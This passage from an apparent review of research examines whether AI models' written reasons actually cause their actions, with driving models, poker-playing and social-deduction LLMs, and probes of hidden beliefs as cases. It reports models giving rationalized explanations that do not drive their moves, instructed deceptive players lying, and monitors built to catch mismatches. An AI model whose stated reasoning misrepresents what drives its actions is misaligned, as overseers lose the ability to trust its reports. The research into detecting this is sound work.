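Even a true reason may play no part in the action. Let $x$ be everything the model receives, $c$ the reason it writes and $a$ the path. The model generates them in order:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x).$$

The second step does not have to depend on $c$. If the images show a red light, the decoder can learn to brake from the images alone. The sentence "Stop for the red light", produced from the same images, would then accurately describe the scene and the action but have no effect on the path.

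Manalu and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various inputs. Song's group found that planning could stay strong without written reasoning or even images, and called the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". But comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the reason it has just written. To test this, Manalu and colleagues changed the reason and reran the decoder.

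### Changing the reason but not the scene

Their study covers four models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of symbols. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share the design described above, but the version of R1 in the study was trained only to imitate examples, while 1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers from the language model instead of the written text.

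The researchers altered each model's own reasoning in five ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" becomes an empty string |
| Filler | The reason becomes a row of dots of the same length |
| Swap | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" becomes a decision from another scene, to accelerate |
| Rewrite | "Nudge left" for a truck on the right becomes "Nudge right" for a truck on the left |
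| Negate | A reason to stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear |

To measure the effect, they compared the new path with the one the model produced from its original reason. If the two paths have waypoints $w'_1, \dots, w'_H$ and $w_1, \dots, w_H$, the average displacement is

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert w'_i - w_i \rVert.$$

They then subtracted the displacement caused by a paraphrase of the original reason.

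In the negated example, the model's own reason is "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." The altered reason begins "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop" and has the car continue at its current speed. The pedestrian is still in the images. The distances below are invented for a car travelling at 5 metres per second.

| Distance travelled after | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
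|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reason (car stops) | 4 m | 7 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Altered reason, fully followed | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| Displacement | 1 m | 3 m | 7 m | 12 m |

The average displacement is 5.75 m. If a paraphrase shifted the path by 0.1 m, the score would be 5.65 m. With the same paraphrase shift, a model that stopped for the pedestrian exactly as before would score −0.1 m.

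The real scores were much smaller. The next table gives each model's average in metres and the displacement when the researchers blanked the camera images. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
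| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing their stated reasons affected AutoVLA and ORION more than giving them false ones did. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with dots changed its path more than reversing its decision did. For these two models, the presence of ordinary text mattered more than its meaning.

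Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the text's meaning. The largest effect, 0.639 m, is 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues treat as weak coupling. That comparison is a little harsh, since a car without images has almost no information about the road. A 0.6 m shift could be most of the maneuver when the car nudges around a truck, but it would be very little if the decision to stop had changed. The averages include both kinds of scene, so they don't show how often the path fully followed the text.

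Another possible objection is that a good driver should ignore a false reason. If the images show a pedestrian but the stated reason is that the road is clear, stopping is the safe choice. A model that stops in this case might still use its reasons when they agree with the images.

Deleting the reason avoids this conflict. With no reason, Alpamayo 1.5's path changed only 0.005 m more than it did with a paraphrase. So although a false reason can steer this model, on ordinary drives the model seems to take much the same path with or without a reason. If so, its stated reason usually doesn't cause its actions.

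Other evidence on these models is mostly compatible with this. According to Yu and colleagues, another study, VLADriveBench, found that reasoning shaped Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's. When Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory reasons in a single scene, its path didn't change. That result can fit with an average shift of 0.6 m, because many scenes could have no shift.

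### Stating left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unaltered reasons matched the paths that followed. For every scene where the reason specified going left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
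| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA's stated reasons predicted its paths well, but altering them barely changed those paths. Presumably the images and driving instructions led to both, which would make the reasons like the green lamp in the invented corridor. Altering Alpamayo 1.5's reasons did change its path, but its stated direction predicted where the path went no better than chance.

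The coin-toss result is probably too pessimistic, though. Yu and colleagues point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up well to the right of where it started. The Alpamayo reasons quoted by Manalu and colleagues are often about nudges, so bends could explain many of the apparent contradictions.

Yu and colleagues judged Alpamayo 1.5's paths by hand and found that 74 of the 100 reliable reasons matched the path. This figure covers decisions about speed as well as direction, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46%. Mismatches were a useful warning of unsafe driving, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

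The researchers built an automatic monitor that uses a language model as a judge to catch such mismatches. Given only the raw waypoints, four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Adding information about the car's position relative to its lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82. The monitor can work even if the stated reasons aren't faithful, because a disagreement between text and path signals a problem whichever one is wrong.

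### Erasing the truck

In their second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's reason depended on, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model generate a new reason and path. They did this for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA.

None of the new reasons treated the missing object as present, which is encouraging because it shows that the models weren't just repeating common driving phrases. But the path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its stated reason changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers inspected all the cases but don't report how often this happened.

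The truck example shows why checking that an explanation responds to the scene isn't enough. The first reason was grounded and disappeared when the truck did, as a faithful reason should. But the car's path stayed the same, and only this shows that the truck probably had little effect on it.

### Pinocchio: rewarding reasons that fit the path

If a car's stated reasons don't match its path, one remedy is to train them to agree. NVIDIA had already done some of this, and reported that reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo-R1's reasoning-action consistency by 37%. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement between the stated action and the path is too weak a requirement, because the earlier steps of the reasoning can still be false or disconnected.

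The researchers first compared Alpamayo's reasons before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at 200 scenes and judged whether the two reasons differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the one a human driver took. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reason had also improved. But the paths often got better when the reason was unchanged, when both reasons were wrong, and even when the older reason was better.

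Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. The training produced better paths with equally bad reasons, which suggests that it improved the decoder directly, but the decoder may still use the text.

The researchers then trained a planner of their own that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short action label such as "yield, lane keeping". It then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain:

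- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the action label
- the action label and the path
- the justification and the path.

Pinocchio learned from 40,000 examples, some with planted contradictions, such as a justification from a different scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each link as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's overall accuracy on new examples was 87%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

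During training, the planner gets a reward for staying close to the human driver's path, a reward for using the right format, and a consistency reward. If $P_e$ is Pinocchio's probability that link $e$ is consistent, the consistency reward is

$$r = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e.$$

Suppose the planner describes a cyclist ahead, justifies slowing down, chooses "yield" and then speeds up. Pinocchio might give the first three links a probability of 0.9 and the last two 0.05. The reward would be $3\log 0.9 + 2\log 0.05 \approx -6.3$, compared with about −0.5 if all five were 0.9. One or two bad links therefore lower the reward sharply, even when the rest are good.

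The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. "Reference match" is a baseline that rewards outputs for resembling a reference answer, as judged by a general-purpose language model.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Path reward only | Reference match | With Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |
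| Image and description agree | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification agree | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and label agree | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Label and path agree | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path agree | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All consistent | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points over the path reward alone, while the path error grew by about 4%. Compared with the reference match, it was better at getting the path to agree with the text but worse at getting the text to agree with the image. Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so some of the gain may reflect the planner learning what Gemini rates as consistent.

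### Agreement is not the same as faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. A planner could write a justification that correctly anticipates its path but compute the path directly from the images. All five links would pass and the planner would get the full reward, even though the justification had no effect on the path.

They also present a proof of the reverse, that a faithful planner always passes the five checks, but it relies on the strong assumption that whenever one step determines the next, the two also agree in meaning. If a planner hallucinates a pedestrian, writes "a pedestrian is crossing" and brakes for that reason, its explanation is faithful but fails the first check because the pedestrian isn't there. Penalizing this is sensible if the aim is better driving, but it isn't a penalty for unfaithfulness.

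Their own test on rare hazards suggests that the trained planner's reasons still leave out causes. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 real scenes, then checked whether the reasoning and the path each responded. By the strictest standard, the path reacted appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), but the reasoning identified the hazard and a suitable response in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to a hazard that its reasoning missed, described vaguely or misplaced.

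The paper's main result from this test is that its system responded to the hazard, with text and path in agreement, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three scenes. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both systems failed in more than nine out of ten scenes.

The tests by Manalu and colleagues provide weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's text affect its driving more. All three changes to the text's meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path further than Alpamayo-R1's, and the main difference between those models is the extra reinforcement learning. But Alpamayo 1.5 was also the model whose path changed least when its stated reason was removed, and its stated direction was no more accurate.

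Training for agreement may also fail to teach a model which objects matter. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether a parked car or a green light was affecting the vehicle's behavior. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while its matched general-purpose model answered 70.6% correctly. Chembu and colleagues attribute the largest losses to rewards that tie reasoning to familiar paths. But they compared only four such pairs of models and counted unreadable answers as wrong, so poor formatting may explain some of the loss.

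The obvious next experiment is to alter the text of the Pinocchio-trained planner and see whether its path changes to match, as Manalu and colleagues did with their planner. Foutter and colleagues report no such test. One of their baselines rewarded the planner when its path was more probable with its own reasoning than with reasoning for a different maneuver, which is closer to rewarding faithfulness. They scored that baseline on consistency too, where it did about as well as the path reward alone (43.9%), so it's unknown whether its reasons had more influence on its paths.

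### AXIS: asking a simulator before explaining

In AXIS, a system by Gyevnár and colleagues, a separate language model explains the car's behavior afterwards. It receives a question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?", along with the positions, speeds and actions of the vehicles that the car has observed so far. Before answering, it runs experiments in a driving simulator, for which it can use four kinds of query.

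| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts a new vehicle at a chosen position with a chosen goal |
| Remove | Takes a vehicle out and reruns the scene |
| What if | Makes a vehicle do something different from a chosen moment |
| What | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a chosen time |

After each query, the simulator returns the new movements and how well the car did on measures such as journey time and smoothness. The language model writes a provisional explanation and chooses another query. It can stop whenever it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation based on everything it has learned. The models used about five rounds on average.

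In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car moves into the left lane. A single observation shows both vehicles and the lane change, but not which facts mattered or what the car avoided. The language model DeepSeek-V3 tested two alternatives. When the car stayed in its lane, it had to slow down significantly, and when vehicle 1 didn't merge, the car carried on without changing lanes. These results gave DeepSeek-V3 experimental evidence for explaining the lane change as a response to vehicle 1.

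The simulation is much better evidence than a reason the car generated for its own action, because the simulated car runs the same planning algorithm as the original. If the car no longer changes lanes when vehicle 1 is removed, vehicle 1 affected the decision. The simulation also lets the explanation include delays and collisions that hadn't happened yet when the car acted. In that respect it resembles the staircase predictor from earlier work by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, but AXIS doesn't need access to the agent's training.

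Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios. Five scenarios involved normal driving, two included a vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from the car. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account. It also used the explanation to choose the car's goal and next maneuver, with four options for each. The table compares explanations written with and without the simulator.

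| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favors AXIS. AXIS produced an explanation in each round, and the researchers reported the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the baseline had only one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores would raise the average even if the simulator didn't help.

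The researchers didn't use the prediction scores to choose the round, so these scores don't have that problem, but they are more mixed. Goal prediction improved for four of the five models, usually by three to five questions out of 22. Next-action prediction improved for two and fell slightly for the other three. Explanations written without the simulator mostly didn't improve goal prediction over giving no explanation, which makes the improvement with AXIS more valuable.

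### What simulation adds and what it costs

Simulation helps least where the car's view is most limited. In one of the three scenarios with hidden vehicles, a building blocks the car's view to the right, and vehicle 1 stops on the main road for no visible reason. The car infers that something behind the building is blocking vehicle 1, and uses the gap to turn left. The faithful explanation for the turn is this inference rather than the hidden vehicle.

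The five models' AXIS explanations of this turn averaged between 2.3 and 2.9 for correctness over all rounds, about the same as without the simulator. In the seven scenarios without hidden vehicles, the simulator raised average correctness in 22 of 35 combinations of model and scenario, compared with 5 of 15 in the three scenarios with hidden vehicles. These counts are rough because each scenario had only one to three questions, but they don't suggest that simulation makes up for what the car couldn't see.

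Removing or redirecting a visible vehicle probably doesn't reveal what the car had inferred about a hidden one. The language model would have to add a vehicle behind the building and then check whether vehicle 1's behavior made sense. If the simulator starts from the global state instead, the hidden vehicle may drive into view. The explainer could then cite it as the reason, which is the mistake the complete-view explainer made with the truck outside the frog's window.

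Simulation is also slow. Five rounds require several reruns of the scene and about ten responses from the language model, so AXIS suits an investigation after a drive better than a running commentary. It also needs a simulator that can run the car's own policy and make the other vehicles react realistically. Even with good simulation results, the language model can still misuse them. In later rounds, Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle irrelevant to the question and based its whole explanation on what happened next.

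The AXIS experiments used a two-dimensional simulator with exact positions, a far simpler input than the camera images Alpamayo receives. But Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from real drives, and erasing a truck from the images is already a version of the "remove" query. An explainer could use such tools to check a driving model's stated reason before showing it to anyone. If Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was nudging right because of a truck, but took the same path with the truck erased, the explainer could report that the truck did not affect the path.

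## Poker and social deduction: checking what language models say about their own moves

Some language models play a game and explain their moves in the same response. The player and the explainer then receive the same information, so the explanation can't rely on anything that only the explainer saw. But the model can still misstate what it saw, or give a sensible reason for a move it would have made without that reason.

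Researchers have looked for both problems in poker and in social deduction games, where players try to work out who has a secret role. Each player sees only part of the game state, but the software records all of it, so a program can check much of what a player writes. These checks are useful because the search and rescue study gave no reason to rely on readers to catch mistakes.

### Turning a poker player's reasons into claims

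In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. The first three shared cards are the flop, the fourth is the turn and the fifth is the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, play against each other and against five simple programs with fixed playing styles.

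Before each move, the model writes one or two sentences of explanation and fills in a short form. It labels its hand weak, medium or strong, and its attitude to risk conservative, neutral or aggressive. It also chooses a goal, which can be minimizing loss, taking a small edge, maximizing value or bluffing. The form makes the reasons much easier to check because a program can compare the label "conservative" with the size of the bet, while a sentence like "I'm being careful here" could describe many different bets.

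The checks use two reference values. The first is the pot odds, which are the share of the final pot that the player has to pay to stay in:

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{call}}{\text{pot} + \text{call}}.$$

The second is equity, the player's chance of winning the hand. The software estimates it by dealing the unseen cards at random about 1,000 times. If equity is higher than the pot odds and there is no later betting, calling makes money on average.

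The equity estimate uses only cards the player can see, so a player can't fail the check for not knowing an opponent's cards. An estimate based on the global state would have created that risk.

### One decision, checked with numbers

In this invented example, the pot is 120 chips and an opponent bets 60, making it 180. The player must pay 60 to call, so the pot odds are $60/240 = 0.25$. The player's equity is 0.20. On average, calling would gain

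$$0.20 \times 180 - 0.80 \times 60 = -12 \text{ chips},$$

so folding is better than calling.

Suppose the player writes that its hand is weak, its attitude is conservative and its goal is to minimize loss, and then folds. Its claims match both the numbers and the move, so the explanation counts as *faithful*. If it writes the same thing but raises by 150 chips, which is 83% of the pot, the explanation counts as *rationalized*, because the instructions for the checks treat a raise of at least 75% of the pot as inconsistent with "conservative". An explanation that leaves out something important, such as how strong the hand is, also counts as rationalized.

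*Uncertain* is for borderline cases. If a player's equity were 0.24, calling would lose only 2.4 chips on average, and if the player said it called "to take a small edge", it would be hard to tell whether it had given a bad reason or slightly misjudged its chances.

The checks establish less than these names suggest. "Faithful" here means that the stated reasons, the numbers and the move agree, which could happen even if the player didn't use those reasons to choose the move.

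### What happens after the flop

A program with fixed rules and a language model acting as a judge marked 2,427 decisions. The table shows the share of explanations each classed as rationalized.

| Stage | Decisions | Fixed rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Flop | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Turn | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| River | 192 | 39% | 65% |

The judge rated explanations much worse once shared cards appeared, and the ratings stayed about that low afterward. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the game becomes more complex.

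Explanations probably fit the game less well after the flop, but the checks may exaggerate the change. The fixed rules classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalized, compared with 11% of the others, and high-risk actions were more common on the river (17%) than before the flop (9%). Without them, the share of actions classed as rationalized still rises from roughly 7% to 27%, so high-risk actions account for only part of the trend.

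A bigger worry is that the equity estimate is calculated as if opponents held random cards, regardless of how they have bet. Someone who has raised after every new card probably doesn't have a random hand. Suppose a player holds a pair of jacks that would beat most random hands, but calls it "medium" because an opponent keeps raising. That is sound reasoning, but the judge would compare "medium" with a reference of "strong". This could happen more often the longer the betting goes on.

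The judges also became less reliable on the turn and river, where an individual judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.30 with a stricter set of fixed rules (1 is perfect agreement). So there is good evidence of more mismatches later in the hand, but much weaker evidence that the players were inventing reasons.

### Does a belief about an opponent change the move?

The players also keep a profile of each opponent, with five traits such as aggressiveness rated from 0 to 1. An explanation can cite a profile, for example by saying that an opponent bluffs a lot. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ratings affect play by changing one and asking for the move again. They shifted each rating $p$ to

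$$p' = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p) \pm 2.5\big),$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A rating of 0.5 becomes about 0.92 or 0.08, which is a large change.

The move changed in about 26% of cases, and the researchers report that 89% of the results were consistent with the expected direction. But asking again with the same ratings changed the move about as often. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the move changed about 28% of the time whether the ratings were changed or kept the same.

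The researchers argue that the direction of the changes distinguishes them from random variation, but their figures make this hard to accept for several models. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 percentage points less often whether they raised or lowered an opponent's aggressiveness rating. If the rating were guiding the move, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects. The profiles may matter, but this experiment doesn't establish that, so an explanation that cites a profile could easily be citing something that made no difference.

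### Checking statements against what a player saw

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) build a social deduction game in which six players move around a map of ten rooms. Five are Geese, who have tasks to complete, and one is a Duck, who secretly kills Geese. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the players describe where they have been, accuse each other and vote on whom to eject. The Geese win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the Duck.

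A player sees the people and bodies in its current room, plus anyone arriving or leaving. It also has a map that doesn't show the other players and a record of what it has seen. All the players are language models that accept images: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7.

To check a statement, a language model (GPT-5.5) first splits it into separate claims. A program that uses no language model then compares each claim with the game's log. In this invented example, Alice spends three steps in Storage, then goes to Medbay and does a task there beside Bob. At the meeting she says, "I was in Storage the whole time doing my task. I saw Bob in Medbay. I think it's Carol."

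| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alice was in Storage the whole time | Near miss, because she was there only briefly |
| Alice did a task in Storage | Wrong room |
| Alice saw Bob in Medbay | True |
| Carol is the Duck | Unsupported, if Alice never saw Carol and nobody else had named her |

When a player claims to have seen someone, the program checks whether the two players could see each other. But when a player claims that someone *was* in a room, it appears to check only whether that person was there. If Alice guessed correctly that Dave was in Electrical, her claim would count as true even though nothing she observed supported it.

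Across 270 games, 15.1% of the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings were wrong, a surprisingly high rate for players that have a record of their own movements and no reason to lie about them. In one game, a Goose described seeing Diana alive in Security and then leaving, when she was already dead. Rerunning GPT-5.5's games without images didn't remove these errors, so misread images can't be the main cause.

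Win rate was a poor predictor of accuracy. GPT-5.5 won most often as the Geese, in 81.1% of games, but 16.4% of its location and sighting claims were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 won less often, in 74.4% of games, but had a lower error rate of 11.5%.

These players come closest to explaining a move when they accuse someone, because they are giving reasons for a vote. The accuser had some first-hand basis for 45.0% of accusations. In another 43.4%, someone else had already named the suspect at that meeting, and the remaining 11.5% had neither kind of support.

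That last figure could be too low, since just having called the meeting can count as a first-hand basis, and being named by another player isn't evidence of anything. It could also be too high. For example, one Goose who had seen nobody suspected Bob because of "route and timing", which might have been a reasonable inference from what the others had said.

### Was it a mistake or a lie?

Yuan and colleagues use the speaker's role to separate mistakes from lies. They count a Goose's false claim about a location or sighting as a hallucination, and a Duck's false claim as deception. They don't measure either player's intent.

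This shortcut is reasonable because Ducks have a motive to lie and are instructed to build a cover story. But Ducks can misremember too. The researchers counted 22.1% of Ducks' checkable claims as deceptive, which isn't far above the Geese's 15.1% error rate. The two rates cover slightly different kinds of claim and verdict, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a good part of the "deception" could be ordinary error.

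The shortcut also misses some lies. The Duck's instructions suggest mixing real information with strategic omissions, and a Duck that truthfully lists every room it visited but leaves out the murder would pass every check.

The researchers describe the Ducks' lies as crude because most flatly contradicted the log and hardly any were near misses. But if many of these false claims were mistakes, their crudeness is weak evidence of how well the models lie. A better test would replay the same moment several times with the player's role changed from Duck to Goose. If the false claim appeared equally often in both roles, the role probably didn't cause it.

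The extraction step is another source of uncertainty. In a human check, 199 of 200 sampled claims were correctly extracted and judged. But replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 for extraction on the same games raised the Geese's measured error rate from 12.4% to 21.4% and the Ducks' deception rate from 20.5% to 30.0%. The shares of supported and unsupported accusations hardly changed.

That nine-point difference is larger than any difference between the three models as Geese, so it isn't safe to rank them. It is safe to say that all three make many false statements about their own movements.

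### Where the reasoning and the move part

A player's stated decision might not follow from its written reasoning, or its move might differ from the decision it stated. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two mismatches separately in another poker experiment, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The language-model players nearly always did what they said they would, but this was hard to measure. One method searched the written reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the player's stated decision. In the other, the player wrote its decision on a separate line.

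| Model | Mismatch when searching the reasoning | Mismatch when reading the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not usable | 1.4% |

Players often mention moves they don't intend to make. The search method might extract "call" from "I should raise, although it would be safer to call," and report a contradiction. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that these players ignore their own decisions about a quarter of the time.

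The low mismatch rates are less impressive than they look, since the player writes "call" on one line and then again on the line that the game reads. The driving models whose stated direction often didn't match their path used a separate network to produce that path, whereas here only a few words of text come between the two lines.

To study the earlier step, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write out its equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, the player wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, consistent with calling 10 chips into a pot of 50. Since $0.42 > 0.167 + 0.05$, the rule required a raise, but the player called, explaining that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

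About 62% of this model's decisions matched the reference move. Of the 653 errors that could be analyzed, 37.8% involved a poor estimate of equity and 28.8% were borderline. In the other 33.4%, the model had plausible numbers and the right rule, but its decision didn't follow from them. This kind of error made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 errors, so it isn't a general weakness of language models.

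Nearly all of Haiku's rule violations (99.5%) were too cautious. Wang treats this as the most robust finding, but the rule makes it hard to be too aggressive. It requires a raise whenever equity is comfortably above the pot odds, and because raising is the most aggressive move available, any violation in those cases must be too cautious. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, even though a sensible player would often check instead.

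In the example, calling gains an average of $0.42 \times 50 - 0.58 \times 10 = 15.2$ chips if there is no more betting. Calling is therefore better than folding, but whether to call or raise depends on how the opponents would respond, which the pot odds don't measure. The remark about multiple opponents may therefore have been the real reason for calling. The rule may have had little influence, because the prompt supplied it and required the player to copy it out.

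An explanation can contain a contradiction and still include the actual reason for the move. The contradiction shows that some part of the explanation didn't determine the move, but not which part.

Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about hand quality cut violations from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. This supports the idea that considerations outside the rule were affecting the moves. The instruction may also have made the explanations more faithful, since the stated rule determined more of the decisions, but it did so by changing how the model played.

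### Beliefs that the player doesn't report

Researchers can find out what information a player has by asking what it believes or by examining the numbers inside its network. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses both methods on three models whose internals are public: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simplified poker game, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated games in which two players choose between actions A and B.

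The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a hidden fact from the network's internal numbers. If $h$ is the list of numbers just before the model chooses its action, the most basic kind of probe computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $\hat{y}$ might be an estimate of how often the opponent plays A, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to many games where they know the answer. They then asked the model the same question in words.

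The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tests. An explanation such as "I think my opponent usually plays A" could therefore be a poor report of the information available when the model chose its move. (The exception was guessing the secret word in the impostor game, for which the researchers had to use a different and weaker kind of probe.)

Even the internal information had limits. Probes of the larger models were right more than 75% of the time when identifying the opponent took one step of inference, but less than 65% of the time when it took two. The opponent's first and most recent actions were also easier to recover than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues call these weaknesses a gap between observation and belief.

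They found a second gap between belief and action. In the repeated games, they worked out the best action given the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy. If $b(a')$ is the estimated probability that the opponent plays $a'$, and $u(a,a')$ is the payoff from playing $a$ against it, that action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a').$$

Choosing this way would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

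Some of these choices were easy, as the payoffs in one of their sample prompts show. Against an opponent who plays A, the player gets 4.2 points for A and 9.6 for B. Against an opponent who plays B, it gets 4.4 for A and 7.9 for B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A is worth $0.7 \times 4.2 + 0.3 \times 4.4 = 4.26$ points on average and B is worth 9.09. B is better whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need a belief about the opponent. Yet in the sample history, the player chose A in rounds 2 and 8.

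One cause of bad play was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when B was better. The bias toward A persisted even when the order of the options changed. The faithful explanation for some moves might therefore be that the action was labeled A. A model is very unlikely to write this, and checking its explanation against the state of the game would not reveal it.

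It's less clear that the probes found what the models believed. The probes were trained to predict the truth, so they find the most accurate information available in the network, whether or not the model uses it. This matters most for the opponent's strategy, where a simple formula using the game history did nearly as well as the probe. The 95% result, which relies on those estimates, is strong evidence that the models wasted useful information, but weaker evidence that they held a belief and acted against it.

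To test for influence more directly, the researchers added the probe's direction to the network's internal numbers, nudging it towards a different belief. In the repeated games, this shifted the choice towards the expected action in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In simplified poker, gpt-oss 20B stayed at about chance. So the information the probes detect has some effect on the models' actions, but apparently not much.

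These models were fairly small and chose an action without first writing out their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Which sentences matter to the move?

Other models write pages of reasoning before they act. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines which parts of this text matter, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if they keep cooperating.

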